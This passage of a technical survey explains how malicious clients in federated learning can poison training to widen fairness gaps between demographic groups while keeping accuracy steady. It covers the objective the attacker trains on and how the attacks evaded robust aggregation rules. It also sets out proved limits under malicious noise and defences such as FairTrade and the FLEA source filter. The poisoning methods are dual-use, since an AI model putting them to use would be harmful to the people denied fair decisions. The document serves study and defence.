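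An attack can widen the gap between groups with little loss of accuracy by changing borderline decisions. Suppose a lender's model approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. For an applicant with a 55% chance, approval is correct 55% of the time and rejection 45% of the time, so each such rejection reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 0.1. Suppose also that there are 1,000 applicants in two groups of 500. If the attack makes the model reject 36 of these borderline applicants from the group with the lower approval rate, the demographic parity gap widens by 36/500, or 0.072. The model is expected to make 3.6 fewer correct decisions, which lowers its accuracy by 0.36 percentage points.

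Dai and colleagues count all possible combinations of predictions, including some that ordinary training would never produce, so an attacker cannot reach every model in the set. But Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, found that the gap in a trained network can also change a lot while accuracy barely changes. Their 51 clients, all honest, held census data from different parts of the US and trained a model to predict income. Only 104 of its 1,792 parameters acted directly on a person's sex. When Chang and Shokri shrank these parameters to a tenth of their size, the demographic parity gap fell from 0.217 to 0.067, while accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 77.9%. When they instead made them ten times larger, the gap rose to 0.78 but accuracy dropped to 67%, so only extreme bias was easy to notice.

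A change in so few parameters barely affects the distance between updates, which is what Krum measures. If honest updates differ by similar amounts in every parameter, doubling the squared difference in 104 of the 1,792 increases the total distance by about 3%. The median and the trimmed mean handle each parameter separately, but they let through values within the range that honest clients send.

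In Chang and Shokri's experiment, sex was one of the model's inputs. A model that isn't given sex can still learn bias from related information such as a postcode, and it is harder to tell which parameters are responsible.

### Two earlier attacks

In *EAB-FL*, Meerza and Liu (2024) designed an attack that keeps the model accurate for one group while making it less accurate for another. The malicious client first trains honestly. It then changes mainly the parts of the network that matter little for the spared group, and keeps the result close to its honest update.

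On a set of celebrity photos, the attack raised the equal opportunity gap between men and women from 0.23 to 0.41 under FedAvg, while accuracy fell from 91% to 88%. The paper gives the share of malicious clients behind this result as 10% in one place and 30% in another. Krum rejected some of the malicious updates, but the gap stayed above 0.3 in most cases. For comparison, Meerza and Liu ran five attacks designed to lower accuracy, which cut accuracy to between 49% and 55% but left the gap at 0.24 to 0.32.

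Fairness methods can reduce accuracy, so a client that cares only about accuracy may want to undo them. *PFATTACK* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack by such a client. The client retrains the global model to relearn the bias that the fairness method removed, then scales up its update so that the retrained model replaces the global model. The attack aims to widen the demographic parity gap while maintaining or improving accuracy.

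Gao and colleagues tested this attack on census data from 51 clients, with race as the sensitive attribute and four combinations of fairness methods. A single attacker, active in only two rounds, widened the gap between groups in every case, and accuracy rose. They report that the attack also worked against the trimmed mean, the median and Krum. The result for the median is surprising, because one attacker among about 25 participating clients can move the median no further than the next honest value.

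### A client that trains for unfairness

An honest client adjusts the model's parameters $w$ to minimise the ordinary loss $\ell(w)$. The malicious client in Kasyap and colleagues' attack subtracts a multiple of the fairness gap $M(w)$, measured on its own data:

$$\min_w\ \ell(w) - \lambda\, M(w)$$

The first term keeps the model accurate, and the second rewards a wider gap between groups. A larger $\lambda$ makes the attack stronger but easier to notice. Because the client uses genuine data and still trains the model to predict correctly, its update can resemble an honest client's.

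Kasyap and colleagues tested the attack with ten clients, one or two of them malicious, on five datasets common in fairness research. They ran each experiment ten times, with 50 training rounds per run, and reported the averages. They tested FedAvg, four robust rules and two methods designed for fairness. FairFed gives more weight to clients whose own gap is close to the overall gap. In *FairTrade* (Badar, Sikdar and colleagues, 2024), the clients themselves train to reduce the gap.

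The table shows the results for Adult, a set of census records used to predict income. Kasyap and colleagues divided the records among the clients at random. Each cell lists the values with no attacker, one attacker and two attackers.

| Method | Demographic parity gap | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.371 → 0.443 → 0.498 | 70.8 → 72.4 → 71.3 |
| Krum | 0.267 → 0.383 → 0.389 | 67.0 → 72.6 → 71.7 |
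| Multi-Krum | 0.353 → 0.384 → 0.390 | 69.6 → 71.7 → 72.4 |
| Median | 0.387 → 0.408 → 0.425 | 72.4 → 72.0 → 72.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.375 → 0.414 → 0.432 | 71.7 → 71.9 → 71.7 |
| FairFed | 0.368 → 0.442 → 0.498 | 70.8 → 72.3 → 71.4 |
| FairTrade | 0.020 → 0.049 → 0.084 | 70.8 → 70.0 → 69.7 |

Under FedAvg, one attacker widened the demographic parity gap by 0.072 and two widened it by 0.127, while accuracy rose slightly. The attack targeted only demographic parity, but the equalized odds gap also grew, from 0.298 to 0.369 with one attacker. FairFed did no better than FedAvg. When clients have similar data, their gaps are also similar, so FairFed weights them nearly equally.

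In Kasyap and colleagues' results with one attacker, the gap grew by 0.039 under the trimmed mean and 0.021 under the median. The trimmed mean therefore prevented about half of the increase seen under FedAvg, and the median about 70%. Neither rule reduced the gap of nearly 0.4 that existed before the attack. Kasyap and colleagues conclude that robust rules can neither detect the attack nor reduce the bias, but their results support a milder conclusion.

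Krum's result is harder to interpret. With one attacker, its gap between groups grew by 0.116, more than under any other method. Yet Kasyap and colleagues explain another of their results by saying that Krum does not select the attacker's model. If that is true, the attack can hardly have caused this increase. Variation between runs might explain it, but the researchers report only averages, with no measure of spread.

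Small changes in accuracy are also poor evidence of whether an attack did any damage. Only a quarter of the people in Adult have the positive outcome, so a model that always predicts the negative outcome is right 75% of the time, more often than any model in the table. In a separate comparison, Kasyap and colleagues ran an existing attack on accuracy against the trimmed mean, and accuracy was 75.5%, almost four points higher than without an attack.

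For data like these, Badar and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative ones. A model that always gives the same answer scores only 50%, whatever the mix of cases. Kasyap and colleagues do not report balanced accuracy. They also omit each group's rate of positive predictions, so it is unclear whether the attack lowered that rate for one group or raised it for the other.

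### Honest clients that train against the gap

The attack is close to FairTrade in reverse. A client in FairTrade minimises

$$\ell(w) + \zeta\, F(w)$$

where $F(w)$ is a penalty for a fairness gap above a set limit. Clients report their balanced accuracy and their gap, and the server uses the combined figures to search for the value of $\zeta$ with the best trade-off.

FairTrade has no step that identifies attackers. It probably resists this attack because nine clients train to narrow the gap in every round while only one trains to widen it. Unlike Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, FairTrade also works with secure aggregation, because the server needs only combined results.

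FairTrade lost little accuracy in Badar and colleagues' tests, which had no attackers. With the Adult dataset divided at random among ten clients, FedAvg had a balanced accuracy of 78.5% and a gap of 0.428, while FairTrade had 78.1% and 0.014. FairFed's gap was only 0.0007, but its balanced accuracy was 50.2%, about what a model gets by giving everyone the same answer. Kasyap and colleagues measured a gap of 0.368 for FairFed on the same dataset before any attack. The two teams may have used different versions of FairFed, since researchers often combine it with a method that reduces bias in each client's training.

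FairTrade's advantage is less consistent on the other datasets. The table shows the demographic parity gap with zero, one and two attackers, again with the data divided at random.

| Dataset | FedAvg | FairTrade |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.371 → 0.443 → 0.498 | 0.020 → 0.049 → 0.084 |
| Bank | 0.099 → 0.108 → 0.135 | 0.008 → 0.029 → 0.065 |
| Default | 0.108 → 0.129 → 0.201 | 0.005 → 0.016 → 0.090 |
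| KDD | 0.150 → 0.186 → 0.193 | 0.001 → 0.010 → 0.014 |
| Law | 0.003 → 0.042 → 0.077 | 0.010 → 0.046 → 0.049 |

On Law, one attacker left FairTrade with a slightly wider gap than FedAvg. On Bank, the attack widened the gap more under FairTrade than under FedAvg, and on Default, two attackers widened it nearly as much under FairTrade as under FedAvg. FairTrade still ended with the smaller gap on both Bank and Default, mainly because its gap was smaller to begin with. Much of its protection therefore comes from removing bias that existed before the attack.

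FairTrade has also not been tested against every kind of attacker. The attack in *PFATTACK* defeated other methods that reduce bias in clients' training, but Gao and colleagues did not test it on FairTrade. Their attacker sends an enlarged update near the end of training, when honest clients have little time to repair the damage. An attacker could also misreport its accuracy and gap to influence the server's choice of $\zeta$, whereas Kasyap and colleagues' attack changes only how the client trains. Even so, Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, call FairTrade the strongest published method against this type of attack, and consider the lack of a direct comparison with it the most important omission from their own experiments.

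### When clients' data differ, the attack becomes visible

When Kasyap and colleagues repeated the Adult experiment with records divided by a personal attribute, as Badar and colleagues had done with age, the attack did far more damage.

| Method | Demographic parity gap | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.314 → 0.591 → 0.986 | 72.3 → 59.6 → 50.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.329 → 0.371 → 0.983 | 75.0 → 71.0 → 50.1 |
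| Trimmed mean | 0.339 → 0.420 → 0.976 | 76.4 → 67.8 → 51.0 |
| FairTrade | 0.045 → 0.067 → 0.085 | 75.3 → 70.3 → 57.8 |

A gap of 0.986 means the model gives a positive prediction to nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in the other. Such a model cannot be accurate when only one person in four has the positive outcome. Accuracy falls to about 50%, so a server could detect the attack with a small test set. Kasyap and colleagues acknowledge the drop but also describe accuracy as almost maintained in this experiment.

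The robust rules limited the damage from one attacker but failed against two. Krum's guarantee covers three attackers among ten clients, but only if honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. Here, two attackers raised the gap between groups under Krum to 0.987. Honest updates vary more when clients' data differ, so a malicious update is harder to tell apart from them.

FairTrade kept the gap at 0.085 even with two attackers, but its accuracy fell from 75.3% to 57.8%. An attack meant to harm only fairness therefore reduced accuracy instead. Kasyap and colleagues do not explain this loss. The honest and malicious clients may have pulled the model in opposite directions, leaving it a poor compromise. Attackers can also deliberately target both fairness and accuracy, and *GuardFed* addresses that threat.

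### The "up to 90%" figure

A percentage increase normally divides the change by the starting value. Kasyap and colleagues divide it by the value after the attack. For FedAvg on Adult with one attacker, the gap grew from 0.371 to 0.443:

$$\frac{0.443 - 0.371}{0.443} = 16.25\% \qquad \text{but} \qquad \frac{0.443 - 0.371}{0.371} = 19.4\%$$

The first figure is from the paper, and the second is the usual percentage increase. The paper's formula gives a result below 100% for any increase from a positive starting value.

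The 90% comes from FairTrade on the KDD dataset, where one attacker raised the gap from 0.001 to 0.010. The usual calculation gives 900%, but the gap grew by less than one percentage point and was still only a fifteenth of FedAvg's gap on the same data without an attack. The largest absolute increase in the study, from 0.314 to 0.986, is only 68% by the paper's formula.

The 90% figure is one of the attack's weaker results when measured by the absolute change in the gap, although Trivedi and colleagues repeat it and describe it as the attack's strongest result.

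### What an accuracy check would miss

Meerza and Liu assume that the server may test each client's model on the server's own data and reject any model that lowers accuracy too much. This check would probably have caught the two attackers in the experiment with differing data. In the first Adult experiment, there was no drop to detect, because accuracy under FedAvg was higher with the attack than without it.

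In the earlier loan example, if the server tolerated a two-point drop in accuracy, an attacker could cut the approval rate for group B's qualified applicants from 50% to 30%. The attacker could harm a smaller group even more for the same drop in accuracy.

A stricter limit on accuracy loss would make the server reject more honest clients, because honest updates can also lower accuracy for a while, as Rance and Svoboda's XOR example showed. The attacker could still widen the gap through borderline decisions, or by offsetting losses in one group with gains in another. The server has to measure the gap directly to detect this.

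## The proved limits when part of the training data is corrupted

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, prove limits that hold for every defence, whereas the attacks described so far beat particular ones. If an adversary controls a fixed share of the training records, then on some problems no method can guarantee a model close to the best in accuracy or in fairness, however much data it has. They study a single dataset with no clients, so the limits apply only partly to federated learning.

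### The malicious-noise model

The model of the adversary goes back to a 1985 paper by Leslie Valiant. The adversary gains control of each record in a clean dataset with probability $\alpha < 1/2$. It can replace these records with anything, including a false group or a false outcome, but it cannot choose which records it controls. It knows the true distribution, the learning method and the whole dataset. Knowing the whole dataset makes it slightly stronger than the usual malicious adversary, and *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) calls this version "strong malicious noise". The learning method receives only the corrupted dataset.

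A method learns in the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) sense if, given enough data, it comes as close as desired to the best available model with probability as high as desired. Kearns and Li proved decades ago that malicious noise makes this impossible even when accuracy is the only goal. According to *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026), their result is that no method can guarantee an error of $\varepsilon$ once $\alpha$, the fraction of records the adversary controls, reaches $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. The unavoidable error is therefore $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, or about 1% when the adversary controls 1% of the records.

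Konstantinov and Lampert add fairness, and score a model $h$ in two ways. One is a weighted sum of its error $R(h)$ and its fairness gap $D(h)$, both measured on clean data:

$$L_\lambda(h) = R(h) + \lambda D(h)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much extra error is acceptable to narrow the fairness gap. The alternative is to compare error and gap separately with those of a model that has the lowest value of both. Such a model may not exist, because models on the Pareto front usually trade one for the other. It does exist for equal opportunity whenever some model is perfectly accurate, because that model approves every qualified person in both groups, so its gap is zero.

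### The lower bounds

Let $P_0$ be the smaller group's share of the population and $P_1 = 1 - P_0$ the larger group's. For demographic parity, Konstantinov and Lampert prove that for any learning method there is a problem on which, with probability at least one half, the model's error and gap exceed those of the best available model by at least

$$\text{error: } \min\left\{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha},\ 2P_0P_1\right\} \qquad \text{gap: } \min\left\{\frac{\alpha}{2P_0P_1(1-\alpha)},\ 1\right\}$$

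For equal opportunity, let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be the shares of the population that are qualified members of each group, with $q_0 \le q_1$, and let $u = 1 - q_0 - q_1$ be the unqualified share. The bounds are then

$$\text{error: } \min\left\{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha},\ 2q_0,\ 2u\right\} \qquad \text{gap: } \min\left\{\frac{\alpha}{2q_0(1-\alpha)},\ 1,\ \frac{u}{q_0}\right\}$$

The error term is the one Kearns and Li found. The demographic parity gap is new, and it grows as the smaller group gets rarer. Up to constants, the extra gap is $\alpha/P_0$, where $\alpha$ is the corrupted fraction of the data and $P_0$ is the smaller group's share of the population. With the constants included, the bound at 1% corruption is 0.020 when the groups are equal in size, 0.106 when the minority is 5% of the population, and 1, its maximum, when the minority is 0.5%.

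The false records are a small share of the dataset, but the adversary can assign all of them to the minority. If the minority is 5% of the population, they then make up about 17% of its records. They would make up only 2% of the records from a group that is half the population.

In the earlier loan example, qualified members of group B were 10% of all applicants. On the hardest problem with those proportions, corrupting 1% of the training data adds about 0.05 to the equal opportunity gap. If group B had 20 people instead of 200, the same corruption would add 0.5 to the gap, while the extra error would still be about 1%.

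### How the adversary makes two worlds look identical

The proof uses Kearns and Li's "method of induced distributions". Konstantinov and Lampert describe two possible worlds in which different models are best, and an adversary who makes the training data look the same in both.

A lending example illustrates their construction for demographic parity. A lender has 10,100 past applications. The adversary controls about 100 of them, and the other 10,000 stay genuine. The minority is 5% of applicants. Every application has one of four profiles, and the genuine records are as follows.

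| Profile | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,450 qualified, majority | 9,450 qualified, majority |
| 2 | 450 unqualified, minority | 450 unqualified, minority |
| 3 | 50 qualified, minority | 50 unqualified, majority |
| 4 | 50 unqualified, majority | 50 qualified, minority |

The lender can choose between only two models, model 3 and model 4. Both approve profile 1 and reject profile 2. Model 3 also approves profile 3 and rejects profile 4, while model 4 rejects profile 3 and approves profile 4.

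In world 1, model 3 makes no mistakes. It approves 50 of the 500 minority applicants and 9,450 of the 9,500 majority applicants, so its demographic parity gap is 0.895. Model 4 is wrong about 100 people, an error of 1%. It approves the entire majority and nobody in the minority, so its gap is 1. In world 2, the two models swap results.

The adversary writes 100 records that imitate the other world's data. In world 1, it writes 50 records of unqualified majority applicants with profile 3 and 50 of qualified minority applicants with profile 4. In world 2, it writes the records that are genuine in world 1 for those two profiles. In both worlds, the lender ends up with 50 qualified minority applicants and 50 unqualified majority applicants under each profile.

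Half of these records are false, but the data do not show which half. Any rule for choosing a model therefore picks each model with the same probability in both worlds, so in at least one world it picks the worse model at least half the time. That mistake lowers accuracy by one percentage point and widens the gap by 0.105. A larger dataset doesn't help, because the number of false records grows with it.

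The example is artificial because even the better model has a gap of 0.895, and the lender can choose between only two models. A model that rejects everyone would have no gap in either world. Konstantinov and Lampert note that whenever a constant model is available, a learner can be perfectly fair by ignoring the data. Their theorems prove that hard problems exist, which rules out a general guarantee, but many real problems may be easier. Their construction for equal opportunity is less extreme, because its best model has no error and no gap, and the adversary causes all of the unfairness.

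### Optimal accuracy with an avoidable gap

A small change to the example removes the accuracy loss but keeps the unfairness. Suppose everyone with profile 3 or 4 is qualified, and the worlds differ only in which of these profiles belongs to the minority. Each model now wrongly rejects 50 people, so both have an error of 0.5%, the lowest available. Their gaps are still 0.895 and 1. The adversary's false records misstate only which group a person belongs to, and the lender again cannot tell which model is fairer.

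For demographic parity, Konstantinov and Lampert prove that the adversary can in this way force an extra gap of at least $\min\{\alpha/(2P_0), 1\}$ while the model's accuracy stays optimal. For equal opportunity, the bound is

$$\min\left\{\frac{\alpha}{2q_0(1-\alpha)}\left(1-\frac{q_0}{q_1}\right),\ 1-\frac{q_0}{q_1}\right\}$$

With the loan example's proportions and 1% corruption, the bound is about 0.04. It falls to zero when both groups have equally many qualified members, but Konstantinov and Lampert suspect that the factor causing this comes from their method of proof.

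Kasyap and colleagues' attack widened the fairness gap in practice while accuracy held steady. The theorem shows that even a perfect accuracy test can miss such an attack, because the fair and unfair models can be exactly equally accurate. Konstantinov and Lampert add that the resulting bias could go unnoticed for a long time in systems that, for privacy reasons, do not record people's groups.

Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021), in *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, consider a stronger adversary that chooses which records to alter but falsifies only their group membership. They show that even then, no method can give a meaningful guarantee on both accuracy and fairness unless the smallest group is known to exceed some minimum size.

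### What a learner can still guarantee

Konstantinov and Lampert also prove upper bounds, using two simple methods that work on the corrupted data directly. One picks the model with the lowest weighted sum of measured error and measured gap. For demographic parity, with enough data, its true weighted score exceeds the best possible by at most

$$3\alpha + 2\lambda\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \frac{2\alpha}{P_0/3 + \alpha}$$

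The other method finds a model whose measured error and gap are both close to their minimums on the data. If some model is truly best on both, this method's extra error is at most $6\alpha$ and its extra gap is at most $4\Delta$. The method requires $\alpha$ and $P_0$, which a trusted party could estimate by checking a random sample of the records. For equal opportunity, $q_0$ replaces $P_0$ in these formulas.

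These bounds grow with $\alpha$ and $\alpha/P_0$ just as the lower bounds do, so no method could improve on them by more than a constant factor. But the constants are large. With equal groups and 1% corruption, the extra gap is at least 0.02 on the hardest problem and at most 0.45. With a 5% minority, the bound $4\Delta$ is 3, which guarantees nothing because a gap cannot exceed 1.

### Models that make some decisions at random

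The example was hard because the lender could only choose between two fixed models. In *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023) allow a model to make some decisions at random. With probability $p$, the model ignores the applicant's record and approves with probability $q$. Otherwise it decides as usual. The learner can set $p$ and $q$ separately for each group.

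They also ask a different question, which is how much true accuracy the learner loses, compared with the best fair model, if it must return a model with no gap on the corrupted data. They assume that at least one available model is perfectly fair on clean data. False records can make this model look slightly unfair. If the only fixed alternative is to reject everyone, the learner loses a great deal of accuracy to correct a small measured gap. Randomising lets it make a small correction instead.

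For example, suppose a model approves half of each group, and the minority is 5% of the population. The adversary uses its 1% of the records to add minority applicants whom the model approves. The minority's measured approval rate rises to 58%. The learner can bring it back to 50% by randomly rejecting about 14% of the minority applicants the model would approve. This changes the decisions for at most 0.36% of the population, so accuracy falls by no more than 0.36 percentage points.

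In general, the adversary can shift the measured approval rate of a group with population share $r$ by at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)r + \alpha}$$

The shift is larger for a small group, but correcting it affects fewer people. These effects cancel, so with two groups the learner changes at most $2\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ of all decisions. Under demographic parity, the accuracy lost is therefore of order $\alpha$, which is the best possible rate even without a fairness requirement.

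The model can still be unfair. In the example, the minority's true approval rate falls from 50% to 43%, so a model that was perfectly fair now has a true gap of 0.07, but no gap on the corrupted data. Blum and colleagues' definition of robustness requires fairness only on the corrupted data, so their result does not contradict the limits on the true gap. They also describe Konstantinov and Lampert's result as a loss in accuracy that does not shrink with $\alpha$, but in the theorems above, accuracy falls by only about $\alpha$, while the gap can stay large.

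The accuracy lost depends heavily on the fairness measure.

| Measure | Requirement | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Equal approval rates | Order $\alpha$ |
| Calibration | Predicted probabilities match actual frequencies within each group | Order $\alpha$ |
| Equal opportunity | Equal approval rates among the qualified | Order $\sqrt{\alpha}$ |
| Equalized odds | Equal approval rates among the qualified and among the unqualified | Constant |
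| Predictive parity | Approved people are equally likely to be qualified in both groups | Constant |
| Minimax error | A limit on the error in the worst-off group | Constant |
| Parity calibration | Calibration, with each predicted probability equally common in both groups | Constant |

The $\sqrt{\alpha}$ loss for equal opportunity comes from false records that are hard to remove. Suppose the minority is 10% of the population, half of each group is qualified, and a perfect model is available. The adversary uses its 1% of the data to add records that look exactly like unqualified minority applicants but are labeled "qualified". The perfect model rejects them, so its measured approval rate for qualified minority applicants drops to 83%. To equalize the measured rates, the learner can either approve everyone in the minority who looks unqualified, which lowers accuracy by five percentage points,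 or reject 17% of the majority's qualified applicants, which lowers it by about 7.6 points. Blum and colleagues prove that no model, randomized or not, can avoid a loss of this order.

Equalized odds does far worse. If the minority is no larger than $\alpha$, the adversary can copy every minority record and give the copy the opposite label. Qualified and unqualified minority applicants then look identical, so any model approves both at the same rate. Equalized odds forces the model to approve qualified and unqualified majority applicants at the same rate too, even when the data distinguish them. If half of the majority is qualified, the model is wrong about half of the majority, so corrupting 1% of the data can make it no better than a coin toss for the other 99% of people.

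Calibration avoids this because the learner can adjust each group's probabilities separately, so false records about the minority do not affect the majority. This assumes the learner can adjust them after seeing the corrupted data. Minimax error also doesn't make one group's requirement depend on another group's error, but the adversary can make the error in a tiny group so large that the limit becomes impossible to meet. The minimum rates that Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer to gap measures probably share this weakness, though Blum and colleagues treat minimax error only informally.

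Later work shows that randomness can halve the unavoidable error when accuracy is the only goal. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives a method that cuts this error from $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ to half of that, which Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had shown in 1999 to be the lowest possible. The lender's example shows the same halving. Tossing a coin for each applicant to choose between models 3 and 4 lowers accuracy by half a percentage point in either world and widens the gap by 0.053. Blanc also finds that when the adversary can falsify only outcomes, achieving the best possible error is essentially equivalent to multiaccuracy, a fairness condition under which a model's errors nearly average out within each of many groups.

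Randomised decisions can also be useful without an adversary. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example in which a randomised model is more accurate under demographic parity than any deterministic one. But two applicants with identical records can receive different decisions, which a bank or hospital may find hard to defend.

### When the adversary controls whole clients

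The lower bounds apply in full to federated learning if the false records are scattered across honest clients, for example if 1% of every hospital's records are wrong. This is because the bounds cover any method that learns only from the corrupted dataset, and a server that sees only updates has less information than that.

An adversary that controls whole clients can be easier to stop. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) studies learning from many data sources when fewer than half are malicious and all honest data comes from one distribution. It proves that a learner can get as close as desired to the lowest possible error by comparing the sources, if every source has enough data.

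To see why in the lender's example, suppose the 10,100 records come from 101 branches with 100 each, and one malicious branch supplies all the false ones. In world 1, the honest branches have about one record each with profile 3 or 4, and among these records, profile 3 always belongs to a qualified minority applicant. Only one branch has records that contradict this, and all its records have profile 3 or 4, so the lender can discard it. If the adversary instead controlled about one record in every branch, no branch would stand out.

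A learner that merges all the data before training loses this advantage. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that the adversary can then push its error above $\alpha/(8(1-\alpha))$ with probability greater than 1/20, where $\alpha$ is now the share of malicious sources. Even a learner that keeps the sources separate needs enough data from each, because with $m$ records per source the adversary can push the error above $\alpha/(8m)$ with the same probability, no matter how many sources there are. If each client is a phone holding one record, controlling a client is equivalent to controlling a record.

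This guarantee covers only accuracy. *FLEA* (2021) addresses fairness in the same multi-source setting. The learner also needs access to the data to compare the sources, but a federated server receives only updates, and a malicious client can send an update that no dataset would produce.

The assumption that honest clients have similar data matters most for fairness. If one honest branch served most of the minority, its records could look just like those a malicious branch would invent. Rance and Svoboda described the same dilemma for clients' parameters, and here it remains even if the server sees the data. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Qiao for sources whose inputs differ but whose correct answers follow the same rule. In that setting, a learner can protect a separate model for each source, but not one model shared by all.

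The lower bounds apply when the learner has only one dataset of unknown quality, so a learner that also has reference data can avoid them. Konstantinov and Lampert note that even a small trusted dataset can help a great deal. But it must include the rare cases, as in Rance and Svoboda's OR example. For the lender, these are profiles 3 and 4.

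## FLEA: filtering data sources on accuracy and fairness together

The limits that Konstantinov and Lampert proved for a single dataset no longer apply if the data come from several sources, most of them honest, and the learner knows which source each record came from. Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert use this in *FLEA*, short for "Fair Learning against Adversaries". Their algorithm needs no reference data. It compares the sources with each other, discards those that differ most from the rest, and passes the remaining data to an ordinary fairness method.

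As with the lender's 101 branches, a malicious source stands out because the honest ones are similar to each other. An attacker can avoid detection only by making its source resemble the honest ones, and such a source does little harm.

Konstantinov and colleagues used such comparisons to protect accuracy. They also proved that an honest party learns faster from everyone's data than from its own, even if a modest share of the other parties are malicious. FLEA extends the comparisons to fairness.

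### Three distances between sources

Let $R_S(h)$ be the error of model $h$ on the records in source $S$. Let $\Gamma_S(h)$ be the model's demographic parity gap on those records, with a plus or minus sign that shows which group it favours. FLEA uses three distances between sources $S_1$ and $S_2$:

$$\text{discrepancy} = \max_h \big|R_{S_1}(h) - R_{S_2}(h)\big|$$

$$\text{disparity} = \max_h \big|\Gamma_{S_1}(h) - \Gamma_{S_2}(h)\big|$$

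$$\text{disbalance} = \big|\text{share of group A in } S_1 - \text{share of group A in } S_2\big|$$

The maximum runs over every model the learner could choose. A small discrepancy means no model looks much more accurate on one source than on the other, and a small disparity means the same for fairness.

Discrepancy alone misses attacks on fairness. If sex is not an input to the model, an attacker can falsify everyone's recorded sex without changing any prediction or error. Discrepancy can also miss attacks on a small group's records, since these barely affect any model's overall error.

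Filtering on disparity alone misses attacks on accuracy, because flipping every outcome in a source leaves its demographic parity gap unchanged. Fairness is also not enough as a goal, because the model that rejects everyone has no parity gap but is inaccurate.

Disbalance matters when the sources are merged. Suppose one source has 90 people from group A and 10 from group B, and a model approves 80% of each group. Another source has 10 people from A and 90 from B, and the model approves 20% of each. The gap is zero within each source, but in the merged data the model approves 74 of the 100 people in A and 26 of the 100 in B, a gap of 0.48.

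Finding the exact maximum over all models is intractable even for linear models, so FLEA trains a classifier to approximate it. For discrepancy, it flips the outcomes in one source, merges the two sources and trains a classifier on the merged data. A classifier that fits these data predicts the original outcomes correctly in one source and incorrectly in the other. For disparity, FLEA trains a classifier to predict each person's group in one source and the opposite group in the other, which produces a model biased in opposite directions on the two sources. Either estimate can fall short of the true maximum if training does not find the model that attains it.

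### How the filter chooses sources

Suppose five banks each have 1,000 loan records, 600 about men and 400 about women, and a model approves 60% of the men and 40% of the women at each bank. Bank 5 then swaps the recorded sex in all its records. In the merged data, the gap between the model's approval rates for men and women appears to be 0.12 instead of the true 0.20.

FLEA first adds up the three distances for each pair of banks. The table gives invented but plausible scores.

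| | Bank 1 | Bank 2 | Bank 3 | Bank 4 | Bank 5 | Third smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Bank 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Bank 3 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Bank 4 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Bank 5 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.68 |

The score of 0.70 between banks 1 and 5 might consist of 0.46 for disparity, 0.20 for disbalance (40% women at one bank and 60% at the other) and 0.04 for discrepancy, which here is only sampling noise.

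Next, FLEA takes the third smallest score in each bank's row, including the bank's zero score with itself. This protects against collusion. An honest bank always has at least three small scores. If two of the five banks were malicious and held identical false data, each would have two small scores, one with itself and one with its partner, but its third smallest would come from comparison with an honest bank.

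FLEA then keeps the three banks with the smallest values. The cut-off is 0.12, so banks 1, 2 and 3 stay. FLEA drops bank 5, but it also drops bank 4, which is honest. A learner that knew that only one bank was malicious could use the fourth smallest value at both steps. The cut-off would then be 0.14, and all four honest banks would stay.

FLEA uses a quantile $\beta$, which must be above one half and no larger than the share of clean sources. Because the learner rarely knows how many sources are malicious, the default keeps the smallest possible majority, such as three sources out of five or 26 out of 51. This discards almost half the data even when every source is clean.

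### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose there are $N$ sources with $n$ records each, and more than half of the sources are clean samples from the true distribution. Suppose also that $\beta$ is in the permitted range and that the set of available models is not too complex (it has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity). Iofinova and colleagues prove that if $n$ is large enough, the filtered data $S$ satisfy

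$$|R_S(f) - R(f)| \le \tilde{O}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\right), \qquad |\Gamma_S(f) - \Gamma(f)| \le \tilde{O}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

for every model $f$ and every adversary, with probability as close to 1 as desired. Here $R$ and $\Gamma$ are the true values, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. A model that looks accurate and fair on the filtered data therefore is accurate and fair, up to an error that shrinks as the sources grow.

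The main step of the proof shows that any source that passes the filter must be close to at least one clean source, because it is close to more than half of all sources and more than half of all sources are clean. Training on it can therefore do little harm, even if an attacker produced it.

The theorem also covers honest sources that differ somewhat. Let $\eta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that an honest source and the true distribution assign to any event, overall or within a group. Both bounds then gain a term of order $\eta$, which more data cannot remove. The theorem requires $18\eta < \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smaller group's share of the population. If that group makes up 5% of the population, the probabilities for honest sources must be within about 0.3 percentage points of the true ones.

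The theorem's hidden constants are very large. With five sources, two equal groups, a linear model with ten parameters and 95% confidence, each source needs more than 100 million records before the proof's bound on the gap excludes any possible value. Even with unlimited data, the measured gap could still be wrong by 0.25 for a 10% minority and $\eta = 0.001$. The theorem shows that filtering works in principle, but the evidence that it works on datasets of ordinary size comes from experiments.

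### Results on real data

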